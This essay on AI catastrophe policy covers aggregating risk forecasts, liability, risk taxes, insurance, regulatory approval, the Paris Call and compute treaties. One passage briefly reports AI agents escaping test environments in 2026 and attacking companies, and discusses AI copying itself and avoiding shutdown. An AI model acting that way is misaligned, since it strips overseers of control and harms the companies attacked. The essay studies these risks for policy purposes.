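The next step is to correct for how many predictions each group makes. Sorting people into groups creates no bias by itself, as AI Impacts observes, but bias arises when some groups make more predictions than others. If safety researchers in the first example published nine estimates for every one that builders published, the typical published figure would be 18 percent instead of 10. A better estimate would come from averaging within each group first, then weighting the groups by how many people they represent. The weights should also account for the many researchers who belong to neither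 group. Discounting every safety researcher's estimate because of their job would be the wrong remedy.

The method of averaging matters when the groups are far apart. The plain average of the worried group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent is 10 percent, but averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, as in the first example, gives only 1.7 percent. The logarithmic average makes sense if both groups have made random errors around the same truth. But eight weeks of argument barely moved either side, so it seems more likely that one group is roughly right and the other is badly wrong. If the reader can't tell which, the plain average makes more sense. Even a reader who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right would still get a weighted average of about 2 percent.

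Combining estimates tends to improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. However, the questions were all short-run, and the median didn't beat a simple continuation of past trends.

A reader can also watch for evidence that both sides said in advance would change their estimates. One of the best questions for this in the 2023 study was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their estimates, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without any. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 and attacked real companies only partly match what the question described, but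 they should have shifted the sceptics' estimates somewhat. The researchers calculated that even an answer to the full question would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, so these incidents wouldn't have ended the disagreement.

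## Why liability and risk taxes fall short when developers underestimate risk

Worried researchers can warn a developer but rarely stop one. Economists usually suggest making the developer pay for the harm, so that it has a reason to hold back. The developer can pay after the harm, through ex-post liability, or before it, through an ex-ante tax on the harm that a regulator expects. Liability can close the value gap but not the belief gap, because each developer estimates for itself how much it will have to pay.

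### How liability is meant to work

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives the example of a company choosing how much care to take when an accident would do 100 units of damage.

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected damage | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society, since high care costs 3 units more and prevents only 2 more units of expected damage. A company that never pays for accidents will take no care. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it chooses moderate care. The court only has to measure the damage, not what precautions cost or how well they work.

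But the company does need to know the chances. If it thinks each one is half the true figure, it expects total costs of 7.5, 8 and 10. It then takes no care, because that looks cheapest, even though it knows it will pay in full for any accident. Doubling the damages would correct this.

If the company instead underestimates every chance by five percentage points, it expects costs of 10, 8 and 9 and still takes moderate care. However, it may now enter a business it should avoid. If the business would earn 11, society would lose 2 on average, but the company expects to make 3.

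### Full liability and the optimistic developer

The same thing happens in the earlier example, where society gains 1 if AI goes well and loses 9 if it doesn't, so the highest acceptable risk is 10 percent. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent. A developer that knows this but bears only a tenth of the loss will build. Under full liability, it expects to gain 0.8 and pay 1.8, so it stops. But a developer that estimates the risk at 5 percent expects to gain 0.95 and pay 0.45, so it builds despite full liability.

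Multiplying the damages by four would make the second developer expect to pay 1.8, the same as society's expected loss, so it would stop. But the court would have to know the developer's estimate to choose the right multiple. If it quadrupled damages for everyone, the highest risk any developer would accept would fall to 2.7 percent, and a developer whose system really carried a 5 percent risk would abandon a worthwhile project. The court couldn't rely on asking developers for their estimates, because those that admitted to being optimistic would face higher damages.

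The more a developer underestimates the risk, the larger the multiple of the harm that damages must be to stop it. Damages must be more than 11 times the harm to stop a developer that estimates the risk at 1 percent. No finite amount will stop one that estimates it at zero, because it expects never to pay.

The five company leaders in the first example already counted the whole loss, so full liability would not change any of their decisions. The leader with the 2 percent estimate would still go ahead.

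Liability also adds to the selection of optimists, because it deters the most worried developers first. Suppose five developers could each build the system with a 20 percent risk, and their estimates of the odds have independent errors with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. If they bear a tenth of the loss, each has a 98 percent chance of building. Full liability cuts this to 12 percent, but the chance that at least one of the five builds is still 48 percent. Any that do build will be those that underestimated the risk most.

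Better statistics may not stop developers from underestimating their own risk. Parisi and Luppi (2009) argue in *Beyond Liability* that people take excessive risks despite the threat of liability, even when they have accurate statistics, because they think accidents are less likely to happen to them than to others. Similarly, a founder could accept an alarming estimate of the industry's risk and still believe that their own lab is much safer.

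### What courts can do about optimism

Under negligence, the main alternative to strict liability, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the law in Shavell's example requires moderate care. The company that thinks accidents are half as likely as they really are can spend 3 on care and pay no damages, or take no care and expect to pay 7.5. It therefore takes moderate care, whereas under strict liability it took none. But if it thought accidents were a tenth as likely as they really are, it would expect to pay only 1.5 and would ignore the requirement.

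This fits the conclusion of *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007), which studies injurers who are unsure how likely an accident is. It finds that optimistic injurers generally take less care. Neither negligence nor strict liability is generally efficient under this uncertainty, though negligence seems to hold up better.

A negligence rule works better here because the court, rather than the company, decides how much care is enough. American courts don't automatically accept an industry's usual practice as sufficient. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue that voluntary safety standards for AI could acquire legal force in the same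 way.

Nobody knows how much care would make a superintelligent system safe. Under a negligence rule, a developer that met the standard of care would pay nothing for the remaining risk, so it might build a system that no available precaution could make safe enough.

Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, considers injurers and victims who reasonably disagree about a risk. Strict liability bases precautions on the injurer's estimate, while negligence can base them on the victim's. But if the injurer is more optimistic, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages greater than the harm. Suppose the victim puts the risk at 20 percent and the injurer at 5 percent. An extra dollar of damages is then worth 20 cents to the victim and costs the injurer 5 cents, so each side thinks it a good bargain.

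Franzoni assumes that the estimates are known, so the earlier difficulty remains. The bargain also requires victims to be alive to collect, so they would get nothing from it in an extinction.

### Charging for the risk in advance

A regulator that estimates the risk at 20 percent could charge each developer 1.8 before it builds. The developer that estimates 5 percent expects to gain only 0.95, so it stops. The developer that estimates zero also stops, because it can gain at most 1. The tax can stop a developer that no amount of liability would stop, because the payment depends on the regulator's estimate.

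The developer's optimism still matters slightly, because it raises the developer's estimate of its own chance of enjoying the benefit. In this example, optimism can change the decision only if the regulator's estimate is between 10 and about 11 percent.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study these charges in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can sell its AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each additional user causes some harm to every household, including those that don't use the system.

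The developer is more optimistic about this harm than society is. Guerreiro and colleagues call both sides' beliefs "dogmatic", meaning that neither side changes its mind because the other disagrees, though both learn from the test.

Let u be what a user will pay, N the number of households and h the harm that one more user does to each household. If we leave out the developer's own share of the harm, releasing the system is good for society when

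u > N × (society's estimate of h)

Without regulation, a developer that suffers none of the harm will release anything that people will buy.

**Ex-post charges.** Suppose the developer must pay for all the harm to households once it has happened. If it shares society's beliefs, its expected profit equals society's expected gain, so it makes the best choices about both testing and release. If it is more optimistic, it overvalues each user by

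N × (society's estimate of h − developer's estimate of h)

For example, suppose a user will pay 10, and society expects that user to cause 15 of harm in total, but the developer expects only 5 of harm. The developer releases the system because it expects a profit of 5 per user, while society expects a loss of 5 per user.

If the regulator charges an ex-ante tax of 15 per user, the developer will withdraw the system, whatever it believes about the harm to others. If the developer also suffers some of the harm, the ideal tax must correct for its optimism about its own share. In the model, that share is at most the harm to one household, so the correction is tiny in a population of millions.

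The tax is worse at controlling the size of the test. A developer that expects good results thinks they will persuade the regulator to allow a full release, so it values the test more than society does and wants to include more people. In one plausible setting of the model, where quadrupling the size of a small test doubles its chance of revealing the harm, a developer that expects twice as much gain from the results will test on four times as many people. To correct this, the regulator would need to know what results the developer expects. But the corrected tax would charge more optimistic developers more, so they would have a reason to pretend to be worried.

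Guerreiro and colleagues therefore conclude that taxes fail when developers' beliefs are private, but the failure is limited to the size of the test before release. A single tax rate has to suit developers with different beliefs, so some test too much and others too little. Even a simple tax per user leads to the right decision about the final release, because the regulator charges nothing if it thinks the system is beneficial and takes all the revenue if it thinks the system is harmful.

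The regulator can do better by limiting the number of people in the test and using the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model would like to test on more people than the regulator thinks best, so they all test up to the limit. The regulator therefore gets the right test and the right release decision without knowing what any developer believes. If a release would be irreversible, the regulator permits or forbids the system based on its current estimate.

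Financial regulators already use a similar approach. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced limited trials of new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea.

### How much the model proves

Approval does best in this model partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's lower estimate of the risk is correct, requiring approval will keep good systems off the market.

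The taxes they compare with approval are also restricted, since each is a fixed amount per user. They show that an all-or-nothing tax, which takes the developer's revenue unless the developer serves exactly the number of users the regulator wants, achieves the same result as approval. The results match because the developer can't profit from acting on its own estimate of the risk under either policy.

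In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or political manipulation, but a system capable of escaping human control might escape during a test with ten users, or before it had any users. A regulator worried about escape would also have to supervise training and internal use.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of a developer choosing to limit a release to learn about the risks. In their model, a developer does this only if it bears some of the harm. Anthropic may have cared about potential victims or feared for its reputation, but a regulator can't count on every developer to have the same motives.

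### Why Gans prefers liability

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. In its model, companies can adopt either of two technologies that might be harmful, and people learn whether they are mainly by using them. A tax on expected harm can produce the best outcome here too. But Gans thinks it may be politically hard to tax a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. If governments can tax or ban only what they know to be harmful, liability does at least as well as a tax, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst.

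Liability works better than a tax on proven harm because it makes companies account for harm that nobody has yet proved. Suppose an untested technology has a 30 percent chance of doing 1.5 units of harm. The tax would be zero, but a company facing full liability would expect to pay 0.45 units.

This advantage depends on Gans's assumption that everyone begins with the same estimate of the risk. A company that puts the risk at 5 percent expects to pay only 0.075 in liability, so liability barely affects it. The company would still owe 0.45 under a tax based on the regulator's estimate.

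Guerreiro and colleagues also find that liability works perfectly when beliefs are shared and companies can pay. The two papers therefore differ more over whether developers and regulators agree about the risk, and whether a regulator can act before there is proof of harm, than over economics. Gans's ranking also applies to harms that the benefits of a sufficiently advanced technology could outweigh. He accepts that the case for bans is stronger when the harm exceeds even those benefits, as it would in most civilisation-scale catastrophes.

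### Companies that can't pay and harms that end the courts

Liability can also fail when developers judge the risk correctly. A company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction. The next table shows these failures separately, for a true risk of 20 percent, a harm of 9, and a developer that would ignore the harm if it didn't have to pay.

| Developer | Its estimate | Expected gain | Most it would pay | Payment it expects | Builds? |
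|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and able to pay | 20% | 0.8 | 9 | 1.8 | No |
| Too optimistic | 5% | 0.95 | 9 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Owns only 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Causes a harm that no court survives | 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

More assets, or compulsory insurance, could stop the third developer. More assets wouldn't stop the second, because it already expects to pay in full for any harm. Correcting the second developer's risk estimate would stop it, but this wouldn't work on the fourth, whose estimate is already right. A tax of 1.8 collected in advance would stop all of them, including the third, which can just afford it.

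Developers' limited assets are a severe problem for AI liability. At $10 million a life, the usual American figure, the $81 billion from Anthropic's share sale would cover damages for about 8,100 deaths. Damages for the deaths of all 340 million Americans would come to $3,400 trillion.

The nuclear industry has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at the most insurance the industry can get. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap allows quick compensation but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do.

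In a separate case, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer has limited assets and never pays more than its revenue. Liability then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. An ex-ante tax still leads to the right final release but allows tests that are too large. Testing followed by approval still works.

Courts award damages after harm occurs, so they can't award any for a catastrophe that no court survives. Damages can affect a developer's decision only if it expects someone to collect them. Liability might still discourage small accidents that could lead to a larger one, but preventing them wouldn't necessarily prevent extinction.

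### If the regulator is the worse judge

An ex-ante tax or an approval rule replaces the developer's estimate with the regulator's, which may be worse. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell says that regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator lacks knowledge. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he lists differences in knowledge as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are whether injurers can pay, whether anyone will sue them and how much each system costs to run.

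Regulators can be biased as well as ignorant. Sunstein argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people's concern hardly varies with its probability, and that this helps to explain some legislation. Extinction is frightening, so a regulator might respond to the fear rather than the odds. Regulators can also be too lenient, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant companies may shape the rules to suit themselves.

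The table extends the five-developer example to show how much the regulator's accuracy matters. One system has a true risk of 20 percent, so nobody should build it, and the other has a true risk of 5 percent, so somebody should. The regulator approves any system whose risk it estimates at under 10 percent. Unless otherwise noted, every estimate of the odds has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of two.

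| Who decides | The 20% system goes ahead | The 5% system doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers under full liability | 48% | under 0.1% |
| The same, but their errors are half as large | 5% | under 0.1% |
| A regulator | 12% | 14% |
| A regulator whose errors are twice as large | 28% | 29% |
| A regulator that tends to overestimate the odds fourfold | under 0.1% | 82% |
| A regulator, with full liability as well | 6% | 14% |

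The regulator in the third row judges risk no more accurately than any of the developers. It lets through far fewer dangerous systems because it makes a single judgment, while under liability the most optimistic of five developers decides. It also blocks about one good system in seven, whereas good systems almost always get built under liability. Building the dangerous system leaves society worse off by 1 on average, and blocking the good one loses a benefit of 0.5. With those figures, the regulator does better than liability alone if more than about one system in six is dangerous.

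The second row supports the developers' case. If their private knowledge halves their errors, liability alone does better than an ordinary regulator on both measures, provided they can pay and someone can sue them. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise think liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

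Frontier AI doesn't seem to meet those conditions. Developers have private test results, but inside knowledge isn't always reassuring. Mandatory testing would also give the regulator some of the same knowledge.

A regulator that greatly overestimates the risk is a more serious problem. In the example, it blocks the good system 82 percent of the time. The cures and wealth that people miss out on as a result are harder to notice than an accident. Evidence from testing can reduce this error only if the regulator is willing to change its mind.

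Adding liability to approval halves the chance that the dangerous system goes ahead, from 12 percent to 6, and blocks hardly any more good systems. A developer that privately knows its system is dangerous has little reason to seek approval if it expects to pay for the harm. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to collect damages, liability adds no protection, and the decision depends on the regulator's estimate.

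## Insurers, regulators and joint decisions as a check on the developer's estimate

A developer that must buy insurance before it builds needs an insurer willing to cover the risk of disaster, so the developer's own estimate of that risk is no longer the only one that counts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants AI companies to face much wider liability, makes this point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Weil concedes that liability alone would hardly worry a company whose leaders don't believe in the danger, and gives Meta, where Yann LeCun then worked, as an example. But Weil argues that compulsory insurance brings in "a much more cautious actor".

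### How much an insurer can cover

In the earlier liability example, AI is worth 1 to society if it goes well and costs 9 if it doesn't, and the true risk is 20 percent. The developer that estimated 5 percent expected to gain 0.95 and built despite full liability. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge at least 1.8 to cover the whole loss, so the developer would stop. The premium works like an ex-ante tax, except that an insurer sets it.

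But an insurer charges only for what it might have to pay. If the policy paid out at most 2, the premium could be as low as 0.4 and the developer would build. The policy would stop the developer only if it covered more than half of the loss.

Real policies would cover a far smaller share of a catastrophe. Weil puts the largest at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a company can get at most about $20 billion by combining several policies. At $10 million a life, that would pay for 2,000 deaths. An insurer would charge no more for a disaster that killed a million people than for an equally likely one that killed 2,000, and it would charge nothing for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

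Trout hopes that precautions against lesser disasters would also reduce the risk of extinction. Weil would address the larger risks with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a modest accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would also pay for the risk of the worse outcome. In Weil's example, the odds that a system kills a million people are 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it wipes out humanity are one in a million. The expected toll is 8,100 deaths, or $81 billion, which is several times what insurers can cover. American courts would also need new rules, because they now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that expects no small accidents before the large one would have little reason to fear these damages.

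Weil also suggests combining insurance with licences. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. An insurer would judge how likely a disaster was, and the developer could go ahead if it found cover it could afford.

### What insurers can correct

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper. Trout argues that insurers can make an industry safer only if something is already distorting companies' decisions, and finds several distortions in frontier AI. Founders tend to be overconfident, and they are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive and helps competitors too, so each company does too little of it. One company's accident would also damage the others' reputations.

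A developer's limited assets matter less when the bill is $20 billion, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive it. Anthropic has raised four times that amount in a share sale since Trout thought, in 2025, that such a bill might bankrupt it.

Insurance has a mixed record of making companies more careful. It seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. Insurers can also reduce their own losses without preventing any harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information.

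Overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, so Trout wants the government to make it compulsory for the few frontier developers. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even if insurers charged a tenth of that, which Trout considers exorbitant, the premium would be $200 million a year, or about 0.25 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. A premium that size wouldn't stop a frontier developer. An insurer would have more influence by refusing cover, or by requiring particular safeguards first, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

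The largest companies could avoid outside scrutiny by buying insurance from a subsidiary they own, known as a captive. Trout would forbid this, since a captive has little reason to question its parent company's optimism.

### When the lowest premium wins

Insurers also face a winner's curse. If several compete for a developer's business, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the lowest premium, so the developer will tend to buy from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most.

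The developer in the earlier example will pay any premium below 0.95. If insurers cover the whole loss, they charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Their estimates of the odds of a loss have independent errors with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. A single insurer then has a 14 percent chance of setting a premium low enough for the developer to build. With five insurers, the chance that at least one does so is 53 percent. The five could correct for this by multiplying their estimated odds by 2.2, the factor by which the lowest of five estimates is too low on average. That would cut the chance to about 6 percent.

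Trout thinks established insurers have learned to make some correction of this kind, because they charge more for risks they are unsure about, but warns that insurers in a new market may underprice their policies to win customers and collect data on losses. Insurers who underprice car accidents soon discover their mistake, but with a rare catastrophe they might not discover it for decades. Even after learning to avoid losses against a few rivals, Kagel's bidders lost money again when they faced more.

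Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they recognised. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims on cyber policies that year came to only 32 percent of premiums. Insurers did badly with dangers they had overlooked, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. They have heard of AI catastrophe, but they may not foresee the form it would take. Solvency rules also don't force them to plan for every rare disaster. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 percent chance of surviving the year, so a disaster that an insurer considers less likely than 1 in 200 a year may hardly affect how much capital it holds.

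A single insurer would not have to compete with others to offer the lowest premium. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, with all the frontier developers as members. The developers would elect its board and so gain some say over one another's conduct, which Trout sees as a possible remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The inspections affect the members' premiums. The institute once leaked damaging information to the federal regulator about a company that owned a nuclear plant, and two of the company's top executives were dismissed as a result.

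However, the operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. They founded the mutual only afterwards. AI developers might not get a second chance after an accident. A mutual made up only of companies that chose to build would also have the same weakness as the vote among AI companies described earlier.

### Insurers exclude AI

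Insurers currently seem keener to avoid AI risks than to supervise them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that a growing number of insurers were asking state regulators to let them use three standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh, quoted in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

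An insurer may exclude a risk because it can't price it, not because it has concluded that the risk is high, so exclusions don't necessarily show the caution Weil expects. Many insurers haven't decided whether to cover or exclude AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI.

Those policies may therefore cover AI accidents that nobody has priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The surveys covered different people, but they give little support to the idea that insurers are always the more cautious party.

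Several companies, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla AI, now sell insurance specifically for AI, though in 2025 it covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But three developers supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from many customers at once. For society-wide disasters, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by developers, government guarantees or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens.

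### Whose estimate counts under existing laws

Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing followed by approval works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. The main laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to test their models or publish their plans, and leave the release decision to the developer.

| Measure | What it does | Whose estimate decides |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Makes developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The developer's before release, but the European Commission can demand restrictions or a recall |
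| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | The developer's |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Forbids releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's first, then a court's |
| American export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from using its models | The federal government's |

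The European law comes closest to letting an outsider decide whether a model is released. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that ignores its demands. But under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law, developers set and justify their own limits on acceptable risk. An optimistic developer can follow the code and still release a model that the Commission would have stopped, and a recall may come too late to prevent harm.

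California's law makes a developer's optimism easier to see, because the developer must publish its reasoning and can't make false statements about catastrophic risk. The law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below a civilisation-scale catastrophe. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Proposals for a federal law were still competing for support in October 2026.

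### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The official text states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The countries were Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

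*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised ways to shut their systems down, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so each developer still decides how much danger is acceptable and when a test is appropriate. That may be why Mistral, whose leaders play down frontier risk, could sign it alongside Anthropic.

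The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict agreement among the signatories would have left out some of the most capable developers and the two governments with the most power over the rest. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

### A country with lax rules

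The unilateralist's curse can also arise among regulators in different countries. In the earlier example, a regulator whose errors were as large as a developer's had a 12 percent chance of wrongly approving the system with a 20 percent risk. If five countries each have such a regulator, and a developer can build wherever it gets approval, the chance that the system goes ahead rises to 48 percent, the same as with five developers facing full liability and no regulator. The chance would be higher still if one country deliberately set lax rules to attract the industry.

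Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they estimate that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They have drafted a treaty to prevent this. A council led by the United States and China would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could produce superintelligence with less computing power. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions.

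The proposed limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods keep making smaller training runs more productive. They believe the treaty could have worked if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but admit that the political will did not exist.

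The voting rule for changing the limit would matter as much as the limit. The more worried government would decide if both had to agree before raising the limit, and the more optimistic one would decide if both had to agree before lowering it.

### When any one body can refuse

Each extra body that can block a system makes a dangerous one less likely to go ahead, but also makes a good one more likely to be rejected. The next table uses the same two systems as before, one that should not be built, with a 20 percent risk, and one that should, with a 5 percent risk. Each body is as accurate as the regulator above, and their errors are independent.

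| Approval the developer needs | The 20% system goes ahead | The 5% system doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five bodies | 48% | under 0.1% |
| Either of two | 23% | 2% |
| A single body | 12% | 14% |
| Both of two | 1.5% | 26% |
| All of three | 0.2% | 37% |
| All of five | under 0.1% | 53% |
| A majority of three | 4% | 5% |

A developer that needed approval from a regulator, an insurer and an outside tester would lose more than a third of its good systems. With the gains and losses in this example, adding a second veto does more good than harm only if more than about 36 percent of the systems are dangerous. If all the bodies rely on the same test results, their errors will be correlated, and extra vetoes will block fewer systems, good or dangerous, than the table suggests.

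Vetoes also go to people who have their own reasons to refuse. An insurer loses money if an AI system causes an accident but gains nothing if the system cures a disease. Trout expects few insurers would willingly offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover, so a law requiring $2 billion could halt AI development regardless of the risk. Trout calls that outcome a "pyrrhic victory" and suggests the government threaten to make insurers share the risk in a joint pool, as it did for nuclear power. In a developers' mutual, members might vote against a rival's system because it would take their customers.

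Regulators may also know too little. Weil doubts that Congress understands AI better than the companies do, and prefers liability partly because it doesn't require officials to know which precautions work. Trout adds that nearly all the relevant experts work in the industry. A regulator may adopt their optimism if it hires them, or refuse to approve whatever it doesn't understand if it avoids them.

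An industry can also capture the body meant to restrain it. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice. An insurer that covers the whole industry therefore has a reason to keep standards low, since higher ones would expose more of its customers to lawsuits. Developers who own a mutual insurer could press it to set premiums too low. Trout would counter this by requiring the insurer to have a strong financial rating from an independent agency.

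The treaty would have the widest veto. Because its limit depends on the amount of computing, it would stop a large model whether the model was safe or dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and the United States' technological lead, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

If developers could appeal a refusal to a second, independent body of equal accuracy, the share of good systems blocked would fall from 14 percent to 2 percent, but the chance of approving a dangerous one would rise from 12 percent to 23 percent. That trade-off may be acceptable for a system whose worst failure people could repair, but not for one that might escape human control.
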